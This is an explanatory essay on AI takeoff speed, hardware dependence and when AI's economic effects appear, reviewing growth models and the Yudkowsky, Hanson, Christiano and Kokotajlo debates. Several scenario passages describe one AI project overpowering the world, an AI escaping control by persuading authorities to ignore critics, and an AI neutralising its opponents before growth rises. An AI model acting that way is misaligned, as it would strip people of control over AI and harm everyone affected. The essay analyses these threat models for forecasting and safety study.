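# How AI takeoff speed, dependence on new hardware and the timing of economic impact fit together

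## The three questions and why their answers are linked

In forecasts of advanced AI, "takeoff" is the period in which AI systems go from doing part of people's intellectual work to doing all of it, and perhaps much more. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are less certain. They argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not happen if new ideas get harder to find or if some input other than intelligence runs short.

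AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones, which has made questions about AI takeoff practical. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how fast AI is taking over the work. Forecasters disagree about how long takeoff will last, whether it can run on existing chips, and when its effects will show up in the economy. The answer to each question restricts the answers to the others. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different quantities, so the definitions come first.

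### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is the time between two stated capability milestones. A common definition measures from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. The choice of tasks matters as much as the percentages. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research before most other work, because that research is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that know their own workflows better than anyone else's. If they are right, a measurement based only on AI research tasks would start earlier than one based on tasks across the economy, and the two could give different durations for the same history.

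A duration is also a safer measure than a growth rate, because capability has no natural unit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear on the Elo scale, the usual rating of chess strength. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent, and measured by those odds the same progress is exponential. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the date of every milestone and still disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential.

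Progress doesn't have to keep accelerating during a short takeoff, either. AI could replace human researchers, make progress ten times faster, and then hold that pace. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) would still allow this to be called an "intelligence explosion", and it sets no minimum speed because any cut-off is fairly arbitrary. A rough cut-off is enough for sorting forecasts, so here a takeoff counts as fast if it lasts about a year or less, and slow if it lasts several years or more.

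All of this concerns capability takeoff, the growth in what AI can do. Impact takeoff is the growth in AI's measured effect on the world, for instance in the share of tasks that firms have handed over to it. Regulation, caution and the work of reorganising a workplace can make impact lag behind capability. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post that maps disagreements about AI risk as a network of linked hypotheses, uses "takeoff speed" for the growth of the world economy once human-level AI has matured, and treats capability under other headings. It then assumes that if capabilities explode, economic growth becomes roughly hyperbolic too, meaning that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. Under that assumption, answering the capability question also answers much of the economic one.

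### Hardware dependence

Whether takeoff needs new hardware depends on which feedback loop carries the acceleration. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other techniques, and the better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months. Some improvements don't require a new model. Engineers can fine-tune an existing one much faster, and Ord estimates that redesigning a scaffold, the program that wraps around a model and directs its work, takes seconds.

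In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the resulting chips run more AI. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but a better chip has little effect until many have been made. Davidson and colleagues infer that printing as many chips as already exist would take around a year, using the doubling time of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, about 12 months, as a proxy. More fundamental advances take longer. Ord puts the timescale for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, at decades.

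The chip production loop raises the number of chips. AI and the revenue it earns lead to more chip factories and more power, which make it possible to run more AI. A chip factory takes years to build. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) points out that fully automating the loop also has to wait for robots that can do the construction, because building a factory takes physical labour, while software and chip design are virtual. A weaker version of the loop needs no robots, because AI companies can use their revenue to pay people to build.

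Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in roughly this order. Delay is one reason, and access to training data is another. AI companies can collect data by observing their own programmers, but much of the knowledge behind chips passes from master to apprentice at other firms and leaves little data to train on.

How fast a loop grows depends on both how long each pass takes, which Ord calls its generation time, and how much it gains per pass. Ord notes that a loop that doubles its output every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. A slow loop with large gains can therefore grow faster than a quick one with small gains. But if generation time cannot fall below some floor, and each pass improves capability by the same proportion, growth settles into a steady exponential, which may be fast but has a growth rate that no longer rises.

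One can test for hardware dependence by imagining that the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stop growing. If AI progress would still speed up, the acceleration is software-only. In the simplest models, this happens when doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms. Even with a fixed stock of chips, a company can move them from one job to another. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding AIs internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

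### Effective compute and bottlenecks

Researchers combine gains from software and hardware in a measure called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If new algorithms reach a given level of capability with a third of the computing power, effective compute triples even with no new chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, become about three times as efficient each year, and that the physical compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year. Measured in doublings, physical compute accounts for somewhat more than half of that growth.

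The multiplication assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but there is evidence that much algorithmic progress has helped mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. In that case, automated researchers could greatly improve algorithms and see little benefit until someone built enough hardware to use the improvements.

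A second way for hardware to matter runs through research itself. Researchers, human or artificial, need experimental compute, the computing power spent on testing ideas. Economists call two inputs gross complements if they substitute so poorly that the scarcer one limits output however abundant the other becomes. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price moves by 1%. Inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research output F as

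F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute.

If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, then ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). One unit of each input gives an output of 1. With compute fixed at one unit, ten units of labour raise output to 1.82, and a thousand units raise it to just under 2. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double research output, because the term 0.5/L would fall to zero and leave F = 2. If σ were 2 instead, the same thousandfold increase in labour would multiply output by about 266.

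An increase on that scale is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. However, the value 0.5 is only an illustration, and even under it research would continue at up to twice its former effort, though the same effort would yield less as ideas get harder to find.

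### Economic timing

The economic effect of AI can mean AI firms' revenue, productivity (output per hour worked) or GDP growth, and these can change years apart. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, one variable can represent either GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. If it represents revenue, the loop from better AI to more revenue to more chips is already operating, and it could speed up capability without much effect on the economy as a whole. The economic effect has therefore begun as measured by revenue, but whether it has begun for productivity and GDP is still an open question.

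Timing also needs a reference point, and the useful one is full automation of AI research, when AI can do every task of AI researchers and engineers at least as well and as cheaply as they can. This definition again concerns ability, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people in those jobs for longer. Economic impact is early if a lasting rise in productivity or GDP growth comes before full automation, and late if it comes after, whatever the calendar year. Faster growth in 2030 is therefore late if full automation comes in 2028, while faster growth in 2040 is early if full automation comes in 2050.

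Growth might lag behind capability for two reasons. The first is that the software loop needs only narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these, which improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output across the economy. AI could become superb at optimising code, where a computer can check the result at once, and remain mediocre at work that is harder to verify. The second is that gross complements occur throughout the economy as well as in the laboratory. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of such weak links are gone, which delays the large gains.

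### The eight combinations

Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds. In the table, "new hardware" means that acceleration would die out if the stock of chips stopped growing, and "economic impact" means productivity and GDP growth.

| Takeoff | Acceleration needs | Economic impact | What the world would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Software alone | Early | AI is already lifting growth in many industries when better algorithms, on existing chips, carry it to every cognitive task within about a year. |
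| Fast | Software alone | Late | Growth figures look ordinary while systems inside existing data centres go from capable assistants to full replacements for researchers, and then for everyone else. |
| Fast | New hardware | Early | Earnings from widespread use of AI have paid for a vast expansion of factories and power, and the new chips take AI through the last milestones in months. |
| Fast | New hardware | Late | Investors pay for the expansion before AI has any visible effect on growth, and capability leaps when the chips come into use. |
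| Slow | Software alone | Early | Businesses absorb better AI year after year and growth rises, while algorithms improve at a quickening but still moderate pace on a fixed stock of chips. |
| Slow | Software alone | Late | AI spends years getting better at improving AI, and the wider economy changes little until machines can do all of that research. |
| Slow | New hardware | Early | AI revenue, chip factories and GDP expand together over many years, and full automation of AI research comes well into the boom. |
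| Slow | New hardware | Late | Capability climbs with each new generation of data centres, at great expense, and growth barely moves until AI research no longer needs people. |

### Why the answers constrain each other

Chips are expensive and take years to build, so a takeoff that needs more of them depends on revenue and investment, and it cannot run much faster than companies can build factories and power stations. This gives the economy time to change along the way. A takeoff in software can use machines that are already running, without new spending on hardware or sales to outside customers. It could be over before most firms have reorganised their work around the previous generation of AI.

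This is an intuition about tendencies, so there can be exceptions. Investors can pay for hardware well before customers do. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around threefold a year at AI companies, with some outliers, but note that outside investment still finances most of these companies' spending. A hardware-dependent takeoff therefore needs investors to be confident of future returns in advance, which may or may not require visible growth in GDP. It would also build on rapid existing growth, since by another estimate they cite, the world's stock of AI computing power already doubles about every seven months. A takeoff that begins in software could also spread to hardware. If better algorithms made each additional chip more valuable, investors would have more reason to buy chips, and the slower feedback loops would begin to contribute.

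## Scenario arguments about whether the economy moves first

People have argued since at least 2008, long before today's language models, about whether a takeoff in software could be over before the economy reacts. They have argued mostly by analogy, with examples such as nuclear reactors, chimpanzees and the conquest of Mexico. Such arguments can't supply dates or growth rates, but they reveal the assumptions behind each combination in the table.

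### One project against the world

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts later filled a 730-page book on "foom", their word for the sudden runaway growth of a single AI.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI becomes good enough at AI research to work on its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so progress speeds up sharply at about the time AI can do AI theory. If one project reaches that point first, its lead grows faster than rivals can copy its methods, and within weeks or even hours it can overpower everyone else. This requires that the gains stay large over many rounds of improvement and that the project supply nearly everything it needs to improve itself.

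Hanson expected improvement to come from many innovations spread over many firms, so that no single team would get far ahead. He and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists did. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson calls it quite unlikely that one team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take the team from tiny to dominant within a few weeks.

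In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky also asked why earlier tools for making better tools had not led to runaway improvement. His example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had hoped to build a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calculates how much a better Google search engine would speed up its own further improvement. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on web searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Even instant searches would save them only 0.5% of their time.

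Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. The reading guide compares two imaginary projects that start at a tenth the size of the world and grow at the same initial pace. The one that supplies all its own inputs reaches explosive growth far sooner than the one that relies mostly on outside improvements. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore depends heavily on how much of its own research an AI project can do. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, which makes it a much larger input to AI research than web search was to Google's work in the example. But researchers also need experimental compute, and other companies make the chips.

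Yudkowsky's scenario is a fast takeoff driven by software alone, with late economic impact, which rules out the other seven combinations. Hanson's argument counts mainly against this scenario, because if many firms supply the improvements, they earn and invest along the way, which makes early impact more likely. His argument doesn't settle whether the acceleration needs new chips.

### Christiano's output-doubling criterion

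Unlike Hanson's argument, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) includes a specific prediction of how much growth to expect before the most powerful AI arrives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double.

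Christiano calls this "slow takeoff", but it would be moderate under Bostrom's categories, which the research group AI Impacts compares with Christiano's criterion. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

Christiano argues that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of a machine than the machine itself, so someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. The weaker system would already be worth a great deal, so investors would pay for it as soon as it was possible. He thinks the gap between the two systems is probably years rather than months, so businesses would adopt the weaker one quickly enough to raise output before the stronger one arrived. The prediction therefore depends on AI improving continuously, investment following value, and businesses adopting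 AI quickly.

Even if all three hold, AI could grow too fast for the prediction to come true. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total was about 1.01 units. It then grew to 2 units over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output lifts this to slightly more than a doubling, so Christiano's prediction just holds.

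If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI reached half of human output. AI would have raised total output by only about 50% over the previous four years, so the prediction would fail even though AI's growth had been smooth. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, which is close to the dividing line between the prediction holding and failing. But revenue is an imperfect measure of AI output, and the comparison applies only if revenue keeps growing at that pace until it is comparable to the output of all human labour.

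#### Continuity

Yudkowsky answers Christiano's essay point by point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that every powerful system has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but the prototypes were not slower aeroplanes. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have built nothing like human industry.

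Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas engineers will optimise AI for it, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small genetic change still opened up a great many skills at once, so a fairly small change to an AI might too. This shows that such a jump is possible, but gives little evidence of how likely it is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument that justifies putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the extremely low base rate for all technologies, though it treats the question as open.

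Economic value can also jump while a technical measure improves smoothly. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hypothetical language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9% as its compute grows tenfold, right on trend. If the better model can plan a year ahead and the earlier one only a day, the better one might run companies while the earlier one writes news articles. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in reply to Christiano in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time. Christiano's argument depends on continuity in economic value, and tests of accuracy are poor evidence for it.

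Feedback could also turn gradual improvement into a sudden change. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. With a multiplication factor of 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the chain dies out, but with a factor of 1.001 the chain can grow indefinitely. The software loop has a similar threshold between progress that fades and progress that speeds up.

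But the threshold determines only whether growth can sustain itself, and a loop with small gains and long generations still grows slowly. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, a thousand generations multiply their number by just 2.7. Neutrons can go through a thousand generations in under a second, but if each generation of AI takes three months to train, a thousand take 250 years. A sudden takeoff would need much larger gains per generation, or improvements that don't require training a new model.

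#### Investment and adoption

Christiano defends the link between investment and value with an example. If someone can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform the world. The earlier investors would have had six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky doubts that such a weaker product has to exist. He expects the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on the market.

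More money may not bring faster progress, either. *Superintelligence 6* looks at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980 and varied widely afterward, and finds surprisingly little sign of these changes in measures of technical progress. This is only one industry, chosen for convenience, and AI progress may respond more to funding because money can buy computing power.

The enormous growth in AI revenue since 2018 is some evidence for Christiano's view, which requires such growth. It is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he grants that a company might make a lot of money from superhuman translation for six months before something far more powerful appears.

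Quick adoption is the most doubtful of Christiano's premises. He thinks that today's AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and AI in between will take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky objects that technology often isn't the limiting factor. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Governments could raise output now by opening borders and letting people build more houses, and the laws that stop people from building would stop AI builders too. He therefore expects output to stay near its trend until an AI can get around such barriers. Christiano's intermediate case works if deployment time falls smoothly as AI improves, but a legal ban can block a long series of better products.

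Christiano's premises together favour slow takeoff with early economic impact, with or without new hardware. His criterion is weaker than the premises because it also allows late economic impact. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated in 2030, output doubles between 2031 and 2035, and the first one-year doubling begins in 2037. This meets the criterion, but the economic impact counts as late because it comes after full automation. The criterion also requires at least four years of extraordinary growth, so anyone who expects output to start doubling yearly within three years must conclude that it won't be met, whether or not they expect progress to be continuous.

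### Decisive capability without measured growth

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI capabilities would bring about both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two might require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. For example, if AI that could transform the economy arrived in 2030 and took five years to spread, growth would rise in 2035. If AI that could seize power arrived in 2032 and took one year to do so, people would lose control in 2033, while growth was still ordinary.

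He gives several reasons why the economic delay might be longer. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace office workers, but one copy might be enough to direct a political faction. To raise world output, companies must design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas an AI that wants to escape control may only have to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring its critics. Growth could also stay low because rival governments keep their best systems off the market.

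Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. This shows that power can shift before growth does. But although Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, the overall process took centuries, so it provides little evidence about a takeoff that lasts months. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

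He then describes two futures in which AI development and economic growth proceed at different paces. In one, businesses need several years to deploy each new technology. Weaker AI makes money and causes alarm well before a dangerous system appears, but by the time these early products are widespread enough to affect growth, AI research has become a runaway process. Growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. In the table, this is a slow takeoff with late impact.

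In the other future, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and uses them to train a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, a hundred times as much as a professional who charges $100 an hour, so it does little for the economy until costs fall or its abilities improve. It is still clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's criterion, even though the decisive events are already over by then. The capability gain comes from concentrating existing chips in one project, which doesn't fit neatly into the table's contrast between better software and new hardware.

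According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. One of his reasons was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy them in the months or years before substantially better versions arrived. This argument depends on whether deployment is faster than the next major advance. Cheaper and more adaptable AI shortens deployment, but if it also speeds up research, the next advance comes sooner too.

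Kokotajlo's argument makes the late-impact combinations more plausible but does not exclude the early ones, since he allows that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. It also undermines the inference that powerful AI must be many years away because growth is still normal. Philip Trammell raises a separate problem about what GDP fails to measure. *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, puts dates on a fast takeoff.

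### Hardware overhang and the MTAIR model

Both sides of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano can cite existing chips in support of their view. In a "hardware overhang", the world has far more computing power than the first human-level AI needs. The AI's owners could then run many copies, speed up each one, or scale up the system in other ways without waiting for more chips to be made. If software is the last thing missing, an advance in software could have an abrupt effect.

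Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, which suggests how large such an overhang might be. But *Superintelligence 6* contains the obvious objection that if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will already be using a lot of it before AI reaches human level, to make up for weaker software. They also have good reason to put existing chips to work as soon as AI can do part of a researcher's job. OpenAI's shift of research compute towards coding AIs looks like an overhang being used up gradually. A ban on large training runs could build one up again if factories kept making chips.

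*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a model from the project Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) in which overhang can make a jump in capability much larger but does not cause one by itself. Developers might use up plentiful chips steadily as AI approaches human level. If capability jumps for some other reason, however, the new system can suddenly use all the spare hardware.

The possible source of that other jump depends on what is holding AI back. If the obstacle is hardware, there is a jump only if an AI with slightly too little compute is much less capable than one with enough. If the obstacle is software, a jump could happen in two ways. Few breakthroughs may remain, so that each is a large part of the whole, or the last one may be a "missing gear" without which the rest hardly works. The authors' example of a missing gear is the emulation of a human brain, where 99% of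 the work presumably gives far less than 99% of the ability. They count up to nine remaining breakthroughs as few, and 10 to 100 as an intermediate number, which is roughly as many as AI has had so far.

The model treats self-improvement separately. On the software path, an intelligence explosion follows if three conditions hold:

- further improvements do not become harder at an exponential rate or faster;
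- there is no ceiling on ability just above the human level;
- progress depends mainly on intelligence and not on physical processes that no one can speed up.

The hardware path works like the chip technology loop. The paper also describes a possibility that its model leaves out, in which neither path can sustain an explosion alone but both together can. In that case, a test with a fixed stock of chips would show progress fading, even though software was contributing to the acceleration.

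The model's last step links AI capability to economic growth. It assumes that an intelligence explosion would accelerate growth too. Without one, the economy settles into a new exponential growth rate, which the authors estimate largely from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On that evidence alone, output might double every few days or weeks. This is a bold extrapolation from two events, and the authors adjust it for how hard AI is to improve. They also admit that politics and regulation could make output double much more slowly. The table shows how they understand four positions.

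| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth once human-level AI is mature | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Output doubles every few weeks to months | Output takes years or longer to double |
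| Capability spread over many AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson's column shows that one can reject an intelligence explosion and still expect the economy to grow far faster than it does today. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that an explosion will come, but they disagree about whether AI will noticeably affect the economy before then.

An overhang combined with a jump in software favours a fast takeoff that needs no new hardware. Late economic impact fits this scenario best, although the spare chips might have been bought with earnings from AI that was already raising growth. But an overhang gives only a one-off gain. Once the spare chips are in use, further acceleration needs either high returns to software research or more hardware, so an overhang could also produce a brief leap within an otherwise slow takeoff. MTAIR's growth estimate can't settle whether economic impact comes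 early, because it starts from when human-level AI has matured.

### Whether broad automation comes before automated research

Most of these scenarios give a special role to AI that does AI research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against this emphasis. Research is a small part of the work people do, and output per worker also grows for other reasons, such as investment in more equipment. AI that did ordinary jobs throughout the economy would therefore add more value than AI that only sped up research. They also argue that doing all of a researcher's job takes a wide range of skills, so AI that had those skills could already do much of the other work in the economy.

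This argument suggests that if companies pursue the most valuable uses of AI, broad automation will come first and growth will rise before AI research is fully automated. Running AI in every industry also takes a great many chips. The argument therefore fits best with a slow takeoff that depends on new hardware and has early economic impact, and counts against every combination with late impact.

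But the most valuable work won't necessarily be automated first. Suppose automating AI research accounts for only a thousandth of the value that AI could eventually add. Companies might still automate it first if it is easier, as Chan and colleagues expect. AI companies also have a strong motive to automate their own research, because a better model gives them an advantage in every market they sell to. If the software loop is strong enough, automating a sector too small to noticeably affect growth statistics could then change what AI can do in all the others.

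This reply shows that the value argument alone can't exclude late impact. It doesn't answer Erdil and Barnett's argument about skills, because a head start in automating AI research doesn't mean that AI research will be fully automated first. AI might soon write nearly all of a laboratory's code and still need people to choose research directions or judge ambiguous results. If those last tasks take a decade to automate, businesses elsewhere have that time to use the same AI, and growth could rise before AI research is fully automated, even though it was the first field to change. If they take a few months, growth has little time to rise first.

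## Growth theory with hardware held fixed

Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why technology and output rise over time, gives an exact condition for whether a software loop speeds up or fades. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and shows what researchers would have to measure to find out which is true of AI research.

### The law of motion

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms and R for research effort. In suitable units, efficiency improves at the rate

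dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β).

The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects duplicated work when many researchers work at once. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, reflects how ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises unless research effort rises too. In Jones's account of the past, a growing population supplied the extra effort.

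When AI does all the research, better algorithms can supply it. If C is the fixed stock of chips, research effort is R = A × C, because an algorithm that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate then becomes

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas become harder to find. Progress therefore speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. A company with more chips makes faster progress from the start, but whether its progress accelerates depends only on r.

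This r measures the returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the law of motion implies that efficiency also doubles r times each time research effort doubles. Economists can therefore estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI takes over. For example, if research effort doubled every three years and efficiency doubled every two, r was 1.5.

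The condition assumes that research effort rises in exact proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general version, in which the product of three quantities must exceed 1: r, the percentage by which AI capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised research effort by only 0.5%, for instance because people still did some of the work, r would have to exceed 2.

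According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, research on AI and economic growth has almost always relied on this kind of equation. When several models give the same threshold, it is largely because they all start from it, so their agreement adds little independent support for that threshold.

### An accelerating case and a fading case

Efficiency's doubling time is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for two sets of values with the same λ, with times given as multiples of the first doubling time.

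| | Accelerating case | Fading case |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.4 | 0.857 |
| r = λ/β | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 | 25 |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 7.7 | Infinite |

In the accelerating case, the doublings take 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, so efficiency would pass every finite level by that time. That can't happen, so some limit that the equation leaves out must slow growth before then. In the fading case, efficiency never stops growing, but each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the last.

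The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and λ affects how quickly it does. With r still at 1.5 but no duplication (λ = 1), each doubling would take 0.79 times as long as the last, and the whole series would take about 4.8 times as long as the first doubling. Duplication also makes fading more gradual. Neither exponent determines how long the first doubling takes, and without that number we can't use the equation to tell whether the acceleration lasts months or decades.

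### The case that returns are high enough

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that r could well be above 1 when AI takes over AI research. It explains the mechanism with a model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the algorithms are efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts 1.5 months, later ones are shorter still, and the total time converges to eight months.

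Forethought estimates the length of the first doubling by starting from recent progress. The computing power that language models need for the same performance has halved about every six months. Automating research would add a workforce far larger than today's, which might cut the doubling time to a month or two. This estimate is speculative, partly because the first AI researchers might be very inefficient. If they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

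With such a start, progress would be fast for a while even if each doubling took longer than the last. If r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year. With λ at 0.6, as in the table, a first doubling of one month leads to roughly a hundredfold gain in a year. Both gains exceed the current yearly growth in effective compute, even though that growth is partly due to new chips. A takeoff could therefore be fast without new hardware and without ever passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

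Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer vision, the research institute Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and found a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. Algorithms in general improved by a median of 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4.

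Forethought then raises the estimate twice, each time by a factor of up to two. The first adjustment accounts for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as better scaffolds, and the second accounts for new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing, and that growth may have caused some of the progress. More chips allow more experiments, and each new scale of training may offer easy discoveries that nobody has had a chance to make. With hardware fixed, the best guess drops to between 0.5 and 2.

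One reason not to reduce it further is that efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. Another is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. How far such substitutes can go remains disputed, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well research labour can replace compute support opposite conclusions. The range of 0.5 to 2 spans the threshold, and the adjustments behind it are judgements rather than measurements. The range therefore supports the claim that software-only acceleration is plausible, but can't show that such acceleration is more likely than not.

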